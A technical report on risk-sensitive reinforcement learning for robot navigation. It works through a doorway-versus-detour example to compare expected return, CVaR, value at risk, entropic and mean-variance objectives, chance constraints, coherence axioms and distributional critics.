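# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and policies that take uncertainty as an input in robot navigation

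## What a navigating robot maximises and what it can be uncertain about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In robot navigation, the program steers a wheeled vehicle, a drone, a boat or a walking machine towards a destination, and engineers set the reward so that progress increases it and collisions reduce it. Most of these programs learn to maximise their average reward, which can be high even when a small share of runs end in a crash. Two lines of research, which can be combined, try to address this problem. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes the quantity the robot maximises so that bad runs count for more than their frequency alone would justify. The other line gives the control program a measure of the robot's current uncertainty and lets it learn to drive differently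 when, for example, the robot has partly lost track of its position.

### Rewards, returns and policies

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to pass through a series of waypoints without hitting anything. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which here means the location of every waypoint and the position, velocity and acceleration of every obstacle. The robot receives only partial information about the state, in the form of an *observation*, which here is a list of 190 numbers. Of these, 180 are range readings, one for each two-degree slice of the circle around the robot, and the rest describe the next two waypoints and the robot's own speed. An *action* here is a pair of numbers that sets the forward speed, up to 0.6 metres per second, and the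 rate of turn. The real robot picks a new action every 0.15 seconds.

After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. Choi and colleagues subtract 0.02 per step for the time taken, add 10 for reaching the goal and subtract 10 for a collision. They also reward speed in the direction of the next waypoint and add a bonus for driving straight. A robot that heads directly for its waypoint at top speed receives 0.70 per step, so a collision cancels the reward from about two seconds of such driving. The designer chooses this ratio, and a different one would make the robot behave differently.

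The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a worked example with γ = 0.99 gives a reward of 1 a weight of 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, a mild pressure to hurry. One can also read γ as the chance that the run continues for another step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a crash much further off than that hardly counts.

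Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning starts from the fact that the return is random. A robot can start from the same spot with the same first action on two mornings and collect different returns because somebody steps out of an office on one of them.

A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, today almost always a neural network. Many methods also train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that will follow from a situation or from an action in that situation. The critic learns from its own successive estimates. For example, if it predicted 5, the robot then received a reward of 0.7, and the critic predicts 6 for the new situation, then with γ = 0.99 the better-informed estimate is 0.7 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.64. The training algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way from 5 to 6.64. It also shifts the policy, called the *actor* in these methods, towards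 actions for which the critic predicts high returns. Over many repetitions, the critic's estimates settle near the mean of the returns. A plan that yields 5 every time can therefore get the same estimate as one that usually yields more but occasionally ends in disaster.

The *expected return* is the mean of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that maximises only this mean is *risk-neutral*. Maximising expected return is still the usual way to train a navigating robot. The system in *NavRL++* (2026), designed for many different robot bodies, maximises expected discounted reward. The system in *Navigation with RF Cues* (2026), where a robot uses radio signals to help it find a goal, does the same, even though its policy also receives an estimate of how uncertain the goal's direction is.

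A risk-neutral robot still takes every collision into account, weighting its penalty by its probability, but it gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. Choi and colleagues object that this does nothing in particular to protect people from rare but serious outcomes, even where protection would reduce performance only slightly.

### What the robot cannot observe

The gap between state and observation is called *partial observability*, and *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the general condition of robot learning. Some of it comes from limited range and occlusion, as when a laser scanner cannot see around corners. Observations can also be ambiguous. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a camera image of a door, which may match many places in a building, each calling for a different action.

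A robot in this position can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the true state given its observations so far. Suppose the map has an east door and a west door that look identical, and the belief puts probability 0.5 on each. Only the east door has a fire extinguisher beside it. The robot's detector reports an extinguisher 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there is none. After one detection, Bayes' rule gives the east door a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.89. As the robot drives on, its wheels slip by amounts it does not measure, so the belief spreads over more positions until the next landmark narrows it again.

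Computing exact beliefs and the best actions for them is feasible only for small problems, so working robots approximate. The most common approximation stores a best guess and a spread. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) represents the robot's position and heading as a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how wide the distribution is in each direction. Other designs give the policy its last few observations, or use a recurrent network whose memory summarises the past without representing probabilities explicitly. Choi and colleagues treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state.

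Some systems build one approximate estimate from another. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a small humanoid learns to dribble a ball into a goal using only real experience and on-board sensing. Conventional filters produce noisy estimates of where the robot and the ball are, and a learned model uses these estimates to maintain a further belief about the task. This report later discusses whether a policy should receive its belief, or some summary of it, as an input.

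### Three kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. The outcome of a fair coin toss is aleatoric uncertainty, because watching more tosses doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because they can look the word up in a dictionary.

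The coin stands for *aleatoric uncertainty*, randomness in outcomes that more training data would not remove. A pedestrian walking towards the robot may turn into a side corridor or carry straight on. A model trained on a million recorded pedestrians might learn that three in ten turn at that corner, but it still could not predict whether this one will.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from too little data or experience. For example, a robot trained to drive only on carpet and tile lacks the experience to predict how its wheels will grip a rubber mat. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) addresses both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for wheeled and four-legged robots outdoors. It predicts traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commands. Two patches of vegetation may look the same but grip differently, and this uncertainty is aleatoric given what the robot's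 sensors can detect. On terrain unlike anything in the training set, the uncertainty is epistemic because the prediction itself is unreliable. The planner assumes pessimistic traction on familiar but variable ground and adds a penalty to routes over unfamiliar ground.

"More data would reduce it" is true only if the data bear on the uncertain outcome, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a very small example. All the training data come from one region, where outcomes are coin flips. The outcome in a second region depends on a hidden bit that has no effect on the data from the first. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, the robot on the rubber mat would learn nothing about rubber from another thousand laps on carpet, but it might learn a lot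 from a short drive on the mat.

Navigation needs a third category, *state-estimation uncertainty*, which is how unsure the robot is of its own position and surroundings at a given moment. It needs its own category because the robot's uncertainty about its position rises and falls within a single trip, and seeing a landmark can reduce it without retraining. Mehta and colleagues follow common practice and class sensor noise as aleatoric uncertainty, which is adequate for many purposes. Serfling and colleagues ran their simulated robot down a featureless 40-metre corridor, where it had to rely almost entirely on *odometry*, the running count of its own movements. Small errors in that count accumulate, and the position estimate drifts.

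Drift in a robot's position estimate does not always matter. *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (Hakenes and Glasmachers, 2026) tested an agent whose position estimate drifted as it searched simulated apartments for objects. The agent still reached them, because the estimated positions of nearby objects drifted along with its own. A robot about to go through a door needs to know its position relative to the door frame, and if that is right, an error of a metre on the building map may be harmless.

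The boundaries between kinds of uncertainty depend on what a given system can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap heavily when the learner has one measurement per item but separate cleanly when it has two, so what looked like irreducible chance was due to a missing input. In a more extreme case, Serfling and colleagues simulate pedestrians in a corridor using fixed equations with no randomness, but the planner is uncertain about how the pedestrians will move because it has no access to those equations.

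Labelling the source of uncertainty matters when the robot has options such as slowing down, turning its camera towards a landmark or refusing the route, because each of these helps against some sources and does little about others. If the robot must act immediately, a collision probability of 0.1 is the same whether it comes from a pedestrian, a floor or a drifting estimate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue this way.

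Leaving a source of uncertainty out of the sum can also lower a planner's success rate. Serfling and colleagues compared a planner that combined position and pedestrian uncertainty with one that counted only pedestrian uncertainty. In the densest of their three simulated crowds, the combined planner reached the goal in 78% of runs and the pedestrian-only planner in 50%. However, when they set both reported uncertainties well below the true errors, success in the same crowd rose to 88%, so at least some of the result depends on how the estimates are scaled.

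### A doorway and a detour

We can compare remedies using one small example. A robot has to reach a room and can take either a narrow doorway or a detour along a wide corridor. The doorway gives a return of 10 if the robot gets through and −50 if it hits the frame. The detour always gives 5. The robot's position estimate is precise half the time and poor half the time, and the chance of hitting the frame depends on the quality of the estimate.

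| Position estimate | How often | Doorway: gets through (return 10) | Doorway: collides (return −50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | half the time | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poor | half the time | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Both cases together | always | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Suppose the policy receives the estimated position and nothing about its quality. It then cannot tell the two cases apart and has to make one choice for both. The expected return of the doorway is

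0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × (−50) = 9.2 − 4.0 = 5.2,

against 5 for the detour. A risk-neutral robot takes the doorway, every time, and collides on 8% of its trips. Over a hundred trips it collects 920 from the successes and loses 400 in the collisions, and the remaining 520 beats the 500 that a hundred detours would have brought.

Training worked correctly, since the policy is the best one available for its objective and inputs. But the doorway is only slightly better than the corridor. With a collision probability of p, the doorway's expected return is 10 − 60p, which falls to the corridor's 5 at p = 1/12, or about 0.083. The robot's collision probability is 8% (0.08), just below that threshold. The robot would also have taken the corridor if the engineer had set the collision return to −53 instead of −50.

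### Where caution can enter

There are three places to intervene: the objective, the policy's inputs, and the rule that picks actions at run time.

Changing the objective makes the robot judge the doorway by more than its mean return, usually by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. The robot still has no information about how accurate its position estimate is. Adding that information to the policy's inputs lets it make a separate choice for sharp and poor estimates, with the objective unchanged. Both changes take effect during training.

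The run-time rule acts on a policy that has finished learning. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) also distinguishes methods that build safety into training from filters that alter unsafe commands while the robot runs. A robot can combine these approaches. In *DUGM-R*, Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) change an indoor robot's inputs by giving it a map that marks where obstacles are, how they seem to be moving and how uncertain those motion estimates are. They then freeze the policy, train a separate network on its runs to predict collisions a short way ahead, and hand control to a recovery policy when the network predicts one. Each addition helped in simulated hospital deliveries. At the doorway, such a monitor would let the robot set off for the narrow gap as before and interrupt it on the approach.

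## Objectives that give bad outcomes extra weight

A risk-neutral robot takes the narrow doorway because its mean return is 5.2, while the corridor's is 5. An engineer who wants the robot to choose differently, but has no new information to give it, can replace the mean with another rule for turning a distribution of returns into a single score. Such a rule is called a *risk measure*, and the robot picks the route with the higher score. The doorway's pooled odds are still 0.92 for a return of 10 and 0.08 for a return of −50. The corridor's return is certain, so every risk measure below scores it at 5, and the choice depends only on the doorway's score.

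Most of these measures come from finance and operations research, where authors often minimise costs or losses. The formulas below are for returns, so some signs differ from those in the original papers.

### Exponential utility and variance

The oldest of these objectives for sequential decisions goes back to Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Howard and Matheson maximised the *certainty equivalent* of the reward, the sure amount that somebody would accept in exchange for the gamble. To calculate it one needs a utility function, a curve that converts returns into how much they matter. If the curve flattens as returns rise, a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. With the exponential utility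 −e^(−λG), the certainty equivalent is

entropic value = −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λG)]

where G is the return, E the expectation and λ > 0 a coefficient that sets the degree of risk aversion. As λ approaches 0 the entropic value approaches the mean, and as λ grows it approaches the worst possible return.

With λ = 0.05, getting through the doorway contributes 0.92 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.558, to the expectation. A collision contributes more, 0.08 × e^(2.5), or about 0.975, even though getting through is over eleven times as likely. The sum is 1.533, and dividing its logarithm, 0.427, by −0.05 gives the doorway a score of about −8.5, so the robot takes the detour. It does so for any λ above roughly 0.0015. The threshold is this low because the doorway's expected return is only slightly higher than the detour's.

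Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, describe the entropic value as the most widely used functional in risk-sensitive sequential decisions, mainly because it is mathematically tractable. They also show that for small λ it is close to

E[G] − (λ/2) Var(G).

The doorway's variance is 0.92 × 0.08 × 60², or about 265. With λ = 0.001, the approximation and the exact value are both 5.07. With λ = 0.05, the approximation gives −1.4 and the exact value is −8.5. The difference comes from the distribution's higher moments, especially its long lower tail, which the variance does not capture.

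The mean minus a multiple of the variance, E[G] − β Var(G), can also be an objective in its own right. It has a long history in finance, and Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, describe it as very popular in robotics. With β = 0.025 the doorway scores −1.4 and the robot again takes the detour. But variance counts deviations from the mean in both directions, so this objective penalizes unusually good outcomes in the same way as unusually bad ones.

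### Quantiles and tail averages

Value at risk (VaR) looks only at the lower end of the distribution. At level α it is the return at which the worst fraction α of outcomes ends:

VaR_α(G) = min{z : P(G ≤ z) ≥ α}.

At α = 0.2, the doorway's value at risk is 10, because collisions make up only the worst 8% of trips and the 20% quantile falls among the successes. A robot with this objective prefers the doorway by a much wider margin than a risk-neutral robot does, and it would still prefer the doorway if the penalty for a collision were 50,000. At α = 0.05 the score is −50 and the robot takes the detour. The score depends only on the return at the chosen quantile, so it jumps by 60 as α crosses 0.08.

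CVaR averages over the whole of the worst fraction, so the size of the losses counts:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du.

With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of trips consists of all the collisions (8%) and enough successes to fill the remaining 12%:

(0.08 × (−50) + 0.12 × 10) / 0.2 = −2.8 / 0.2 = −14.

For any α from 0.08 to 1, the same calculation gives 10 − 4.8/α. This value falls from 5.2 at α = 1 to −50 at α = 0.08, and stays at −50 for all smaller α. The robot takes the detour whenever α is below 0.96.

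For a smooth distribution, CVaR equals the mean of the returns at or below the value at risk. Many descriptions use this as the definition, but it gives the wrong result for the doorway. At α = 0.2, the value at risk is 10 and every trip returns 10 or less, so the "tail" would contain every trip and have a mean of 5.2. The integral avoids this by counting only part of the probability mass of the successful trips.

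Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made CVaR practical to optimise. (They label it by confidence level, so their 0.95 is α = 0.05 here.) In terms of returns, their formula is

CVaR_α(G) = max over w of { w − (1/α) E[max(w − G, 0)] }.

The number w is a threshold, and any shortfall below it is multiplied by 1/α. At the doorway with α = 0.2, a threshold of 10 gives a shortfall of 60 on 8% of trips, or 4.8 on average. Multiplying by 1/α = 5 gives 24, so the result is 10 − 24 = −14. A threshold of 0 gives −20, and no other threshold does better than 10. The best threshold is also the value at risk, which therefore doesn't have to be calculated first, and the expectation can be estimated from samples.

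Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that when losses follow a normal distribution and every portfolio must have the same required mean, minimising variance, value at risk or CVaR gives the same portfolio. The choice of measure matters when the distribution is skewed. Navigation returns are usually skewed because crashes produce a separate cluster of returns far below the rest.

*Distortion risk measures* generalise CVaR. They use a curve g that assigns the worst fraction p of outcomes a weight g(p) in place of p. The doorway has only two outcomes, so its score is simply

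10 − 60 × g(0.08).

For the mean, g(p) = p. For CVaR, g(p) = p/α, capped at 1, so at α = 0.2 the collision gets a weight of 0.4. Majumdar and Pavone reserve the name "distortion risk measure" for measures that meet six axioms, and under that definition every such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, half the mean plus half of CVaR at 0.2 gives the collision a weight of 0.24 and the doorway a score of −4.4. Improving ordinary trips, those outside the worst fifth, still raises the score under this mixture but not under CVaR at 0.2 alone. The robot switches to the detour once the collision's weight exceeds 1/12, so at this doorway putting slightly more than 1% of the mixture on CVaR at 0.2 is enough.

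### Limits on collisions

An engineer can also keep the mean as the objective and add a constraint. A *chance constraint* caps the probability of some event, such as a collision. A cap of 0.05 rules out the doorway, while a cap of 0.10 permits it, and the otherwise risk-neutral robot takes it. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't. They are less suitable where severity varies, because a scrape against the door frame and a full-speed impact count the same if both qualify as collisions. A chance constraint is in effect a limit on value at risk and, like value at risk, ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are.

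A limit on *expected cost* can take severity into account. The robot receives a second signal, the cost, and must keep its average over all trips within a budget while it maximises return. Suppose each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.05 per trip. The best policy then takes the doorway on a random 62.5% of trips, since 0.625 × 0.08 = 0.05. Its expected return is 5.125, slightly better than always using the corridor, but each trip through the doorway is as dangerous as it would be without the limit. The limit is also risk-neutral about cost, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent scrape can use up the same amount of budget.

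### Coherence, and which measures fail it

With so many candidates, it would help to have some criterion other than taste. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure that has them *coherent*. Written for a score ρ, where higher is better, and two random returns G and H, they are:

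- Monotonicity: if G is at least as high as H in every outcome, then ρ(G) ≥ ρ(H).
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount c to every outcome adds c to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Superadditivity: ρ(G + H) ≥ ρ(G) + ρ(H). In terms of cost the inequality points the other way and the usual name is subadditivity.

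Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should meet the same standard. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot may do. Monotonicity means that if one robot costs no more than another in any weather, its deposit should be no larger. Subadditivity means that the deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly. They also add *comonotone additivity*, which removes the discount for combining two robots whose costs always rise and fall together, and *law invariance*, which requires equal deposits for costs with the same distribution.

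The table sets out how the measures fare at the doorway and against the six axioms.

| Measure | Doorway's score | Choice | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5.2 | doorway | none |
| Worst case | −50 | detour | none |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −14 | detour | none |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | −4.4 | detour | none |
| Value at risk, α = 0.2 | 10 | doorway | superadditivity |
| Entropic value, λ = 0.05 | −8.5 | detour | homogeneity, superadditivity, comonotone additivity |
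| Mean minus variance, β = 0.025 | −1.4 | detour | monotonicity, homogeneity, superadditivity, comonotone additivity |

It follows Majumdar and Pavone's table with one exception. They list only law invariance for mean-variance, but mean-variance is also translation-invariant, because adding a constant shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

The most damaging flaw in minimising mean plus variance is that it violates monotonicity, so a robot can choose a controller that is never better and sometimes worse than another. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the second's is 2, 2, 3 or 4. The robot picks the second because its mean plus variance is 3.44, against 3.75 for the first. The first controller's best result, a cost of 1, lies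 far from the mean and so increases the variance.

The same thing can happen at the doorway. With β = 0.5, its score is 5.2 − 132.5, or about −127. Driving straight into a wall gives −50 for certain, so it has no variance and scores −50. A robot with only these two options would choose the wall. A smaller β avoids this, and a result by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz gives a rough guide to how small it should be. They obtain the criterion with β = 0.5 from a family of monotone measures, provided that no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1. Repeating their calculation for other values of β changes this limit to 1/(2β). Success at the doorway is 4.8 above the mean, which is far over the limit of 1 at β = 0.5 but well within the limit of 20 at β = 0.025. A variance penalty is therefore not always irrational, but β has to be checked against how far outcomes can exceed the mean.

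Value at risk is not superadditive. Suppose two robots each use a doorway of their own, and their collisions are independent. At α = 0.1 each doorway scores 10, because the collision probability of 0.08 is below α. The chance of at least one collision between the two doorways is 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154, which is above α, so the pair scores −40 (one success and one collision) instead of the 20 obtained by adding their separate scores. A manager who used this measure to approve each robot separately would reject the pair. Majumdar and Pavone give a starker example, in which value at risk leads a robot to accept a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion to save 0.01 on a more likely outcome.

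The entropic value's failure is milder. Suppose an engineer divides every reward by 100, perhaps to make training more stable, and leaves λ at 0.05. The doorway now scores 0.0513 and the detour 0.05, so the robot goes back to the doorway, although nothing about the building has changed. CVaR at 0.2 gives the doorway −0.14 and the detour 0.05, so it still favours the detour. Multiplying λ by 100 would restore the old behaviour, but an engineer who copies a coefficient from another project may not notice that the rewards are scaled differently. The failure doesn't show that the measure is unreasonable, since someone who wants caution to grow faster than the stakes will not want homogeneity.

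Majumdar and Pavone doubt that superadditivity and comonotone additivity always suit low-level control. A humanoid robot's cost may be the sum of a term for leaning and a term for looking away from its target, and it makes little sense to talk of running these two "tasks" separately. Their argument for the axioms also assumes that costs are in money, which navigation rewards seldom are. For example, the reward that Choi and colleagues gave their waypoint-following robot includes a bonus for driving straight, which has no clear monetary value. Monotonicity avoids both problems because it requires neither monetary costs nor separate tasks. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists value at risk, CVaR and the entropic value among the measures that are monotone, translation-invariant and law-invariant. Variance is therefore the exception on the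 axioms that are hardest to dispute, and the case for CVaR over the entropic value is much weaker than the case for either over a variance penalty.

### Risk aversion as distrust of the model

CVaR can also be defined as the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities in the robot's model. The adversary can multiply the probability p_i of each outcome by a factor ξ_i, but no factor may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to 1.

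The adversary's best plan is to give the full factor 1/α to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities reach 1. This happens when the outcomes chosen had a total original probability of α, because α × 1/α = 1. The outcome at the boundary may get a smaller factor, and everything better gets a factor of zero. What remains is the average over the worst fraction α, so

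CVaR_α(G) = min Σ ξ_i p_i G_i, where 0 ≤ ξ_i ≤ 1/α and Σ ξ_i p_i = 1.

This is the *dual form* of CVaR. At the doorway with α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply the collision probability by 5, from 0.08 to 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for success. The expected return becomes 0.40 × (−50) + 0.60 × 10 = −14, as before. A robot that maximises CVaR at 0.2 therefore treats this doorway as a risk-neutral robot would if it expected to crash on 40% of its trips. If 8% is an underestimate, the expected return will still be at least −14 as long as the true collision probability is no more than 40%.

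*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved a version of this for whole runs. An adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by some factor at every step, and the product of the factors along any one trajectory may not exceed 1/α. With α = 0.2, the model can be wrong by a factor of 5 at one step, or by smaller factors at several steps, but not by a factor of 5 at every step. Nested risk measures, which the robot applies afresh at each step, correspond to an adversary whose limit resets each time. Chow and colleagues regard these measures as very conservative.

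All coherent measures have a dual form of this type. In each case the score is the lowest expected return over some fixed set of probability models, and the measures differ only in which models the set contains. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this to connect risk-averse planning with robust planning, which starts from a set of plausible models and prepares for the worst of them. For the entropic value there is no fixed set. The adversary may choose any model Q that keeps to outcomes the original model P considers possible, but pays for the distance between them:

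entropic value = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/λ) KL(Q‖P) }

where KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At the doorway with λ = 0.05, the adversary raises the collision probability to about 0.64. This lowers the expected return to −28.2, the price adds back 19.6, and the result is −8.5.

Risk aversion protects a robot against some simulator errors, but not against outcomes the simulator leaves out. The adversary can only multiply the probabilities the model assigns, so an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. The model gives the corridor a single outcome, a return of 5, so the corridor's score stays at 5 however small α is. If the real corridor fills with people at noon and the simulator omits them, a CVaR objective will still send the robot there, with no penalty for the crowd.

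The factor also doesn't depend on how good the model is. An engineer may have estimated the 8% from ten thousand crossings or from two collisions in twenty-five, and α = 0.2 allows for the same 40% in both cases. CVaR of the return depends on the spread of outcomes that the model predicts, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. It reflects epistemic uncertainty only if the model's predictions already include it.

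Small errors at each step can also compound beyond what CVaR covers. If a crash requires the wheels to slip three times in a row, and the simulator puts the chance of each slip at half its true value, the crash is eight times as likely as the simulator predicts. α = 0.2 covers only a factor of five. This protection also applies only to the expected return under the true probabilities, not to the CVaR under them. If the true collision probability at the doorway is 40%, the expected return there is −14, but CVaR at 0.2 is −50.

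### Raising the collision penalty instead

An engineer may object that a new objective is unnecessary. Lowering the collision return from −50 to −53 is already enough to make a risk-neutral robot take the corridor, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to do that.

The objection is right for the doorway, where a larger collision penalty can reproduce CVaR exactly. With a collision return of −290, the expected return is 9.2 − 23.2 = −14, which equals the CVaR. The two match for any collision probability p up to 0.2 if the original returns stay the same, because CVaR at 0.2 and the mean with the larger penalty are both 10 − 300p. If collisions are the only bad outcome and each run contains one decision, the larger penalty has the same effect as CVaR and is simpler to train with.

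The first difference appears when something other than a collision can lower the return. Suppose there is also a shortcut with no collision risk. It gives 10 on four trips out of five and −10 on the fifth, when cleaners have closed it and the robot has to turn back. Its expected return is 6, whatever the collision penalty, so the risk-neutral robot uses it. Its CVaR at 0.2 is −10, so the risk-averse robot takes the corridor. With CVaR, the robot avoids low returns from any cause, including causes its designers did not anticipate. Some engineers would prefer the collision penalty here, because they want a robot that avoids collisions but tolerates delays.

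The penalty also mixes how bad a collision is with how cautious the robot should be about it. If the return for getting through the doorway rises from 10 to 20, the penalty that matches CVaR at 0.2 rises from 290 to 330, and the engineer has to find the new figure. Majumdar and Pavone call this kind of adjustment "cost function hacking" and warn that it can lead to irrational behaviour if done carelessly. But if a collision really deserves a penalty above 50, the reward was wrong to begin with and the engineer should correct it under any objective.

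Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for long runs, one cannot always write a new reward function whose return is a risk-averse transformation of the old return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. An exponential utility of the original return preserves the order but is not linear in that return, so no reward function that depends only on the current state and action can produce it.

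For example, suppose that negative total returns count five times and positive ones count once, and ignore discounting. For a robot that reaches the doorway with nothing collected, trying the doorway is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 × 50 = −10.8 and the detour is worth 5, so it takes the detour. A robot that arrives with 60 already collected will finish with 70 or 10 if it tries the doorway. That averages 65.2, against 65 for the detour, so it tries the doorway. The robot is in the same state in both cases, so a reward that depends only on the state and action cannot produce both choices.

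With exponential utility, by contrast, the reward the robot has already collected cancels out and doesn't affect its next choice. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, point out that with discounting, the optimal policy may change over time even when the environment doesn't, because the effective risk coefficient is multiplied by the discount factor at each step. With λ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the coefficient drops below the doorway's threshold of 0.0015 after roughly 350 steps, so a robot that avoids the doorway at the start of a run would enter it later.

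Limits on expected cost are just as hard to imitate with a reward function. Skalse and Abate show that, outside some degenerate cases, no single reward function ranks policies as such a limit does. In the doorway example, with the budget of 0.05 collisions per trip, the best policy was a random mixture of the two routes. An extra penalty below 2.5 per collision makes the robot always take the doorway, and one above 2.5 makes it always take the corridor. At exactly 2.5, every mixture of the two routes scores equally, including those that exceed the budget.

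A penalty can still work in some cases despite these results. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, and they note that a suitable reward can produce any transformation of the return in a tree-shaped environment, where a run never returns to an earlier state. The doorway example is such a tree, which is why −53 was enough. They object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail and that the reward would not work in a different building. They also accept that any fixed rule mapping each state to one action is optimal under some reward function. They consider this standard too weak because training rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. The weaker standard may be enough for an engineer who tunes a penalty until the robot drives well, but the engineer then needs some way other than the reward to judge the driving.

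The last way around the theorem is to enlarge the state. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that maximising a certainty equivalent becomes a risk-neutral problem once the state is extended, and the natural addition is a running total of the rewards so far. The robot that arrives with 60 is then in a different state from the robot that arrives with nothing, so the two can be rewarded differently. CVaR can be handled the same way using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. With the threshold w fixed, the robot could receive a single reward at the end of the run, equal to w minus 1/α times any shortfall of its total below w. But the right threshold depends on the policy. It is 10 for a robot that takes the doorway and 5 for one that takes the corridor, so whoever trains the robot has to find the threshold and the policy together.

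## Learning a policy for a risk-averse objective

Most algorithms that maximise CVaR do not explicitly search for the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Some train a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns and calculate CVaR from the prediction. Others run complete episodes and learn only from the worst ones. With both methods, the best plan under the robot's own objective may change as the robot gains information during a run, a problem that does not arise in a single choice between two routes.

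### Predicting the whole distribution

A *distributional critic* learns from its own successive estimates as an ordinary critic does, but each estimate is a whole distribution of returns. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′)

where R is the next reward, S′ the next state and A′ the action that the policy picks there. The D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. This is the *distributional Bellman equation*. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.7 and arrives in front of the doorway, where the critic predicts −50 with probability 0.08 and 10 with probability 0.92. With γ = 0.99, the new prediction for the previous step is −48.8 with probability 0.08 and 10.6 with probability 0.92. An ordinary critic would keep only the mean, 5.85.

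A network needs some way to represent such a distribution. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, used a fixed number N of quantiles, each standing for 1/N of the probability. They trained them with quantile regression, a method more common in economics. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = u (τ − 1[u < 0]), where u = sampled return − current estimate

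and 1[u < 0] equals 1 if the sample lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A sample above the estimate therefore costs τ per unit of distance, and a sample below it costs 1 − τ. (The paper's prose swaps the two weights, but its formula is right.)

At the doorway, start with an estimate anywhere between −50 and 10. Every successful trip pushes it up with strength τ, and every collision pushes it down with strength 1 − τ. The average push is

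0.92τ − 0.08(1 − τ) = τ − 0.08.

For τ = 0.05, the average update is negative, so the estimate falls until it reaches −50. For τ = 0.1, the average update is positive, so the estimate rises to 10. Both are the correct quantiles, and the algorithm finds them without estimating the collision probability.

The algorithm can train the critic without waiting for complete returns. It replaces the sampled return with the reward just received plus γ times one of the critic's quantiles for the next state. Each next-state quantile gives one target, and the algorithm compares every current quantile with every target. Many implementations also smooth the loss near zero, which gives the *quantile Huber loss*, so that corrections shrink as the errors approach zero.

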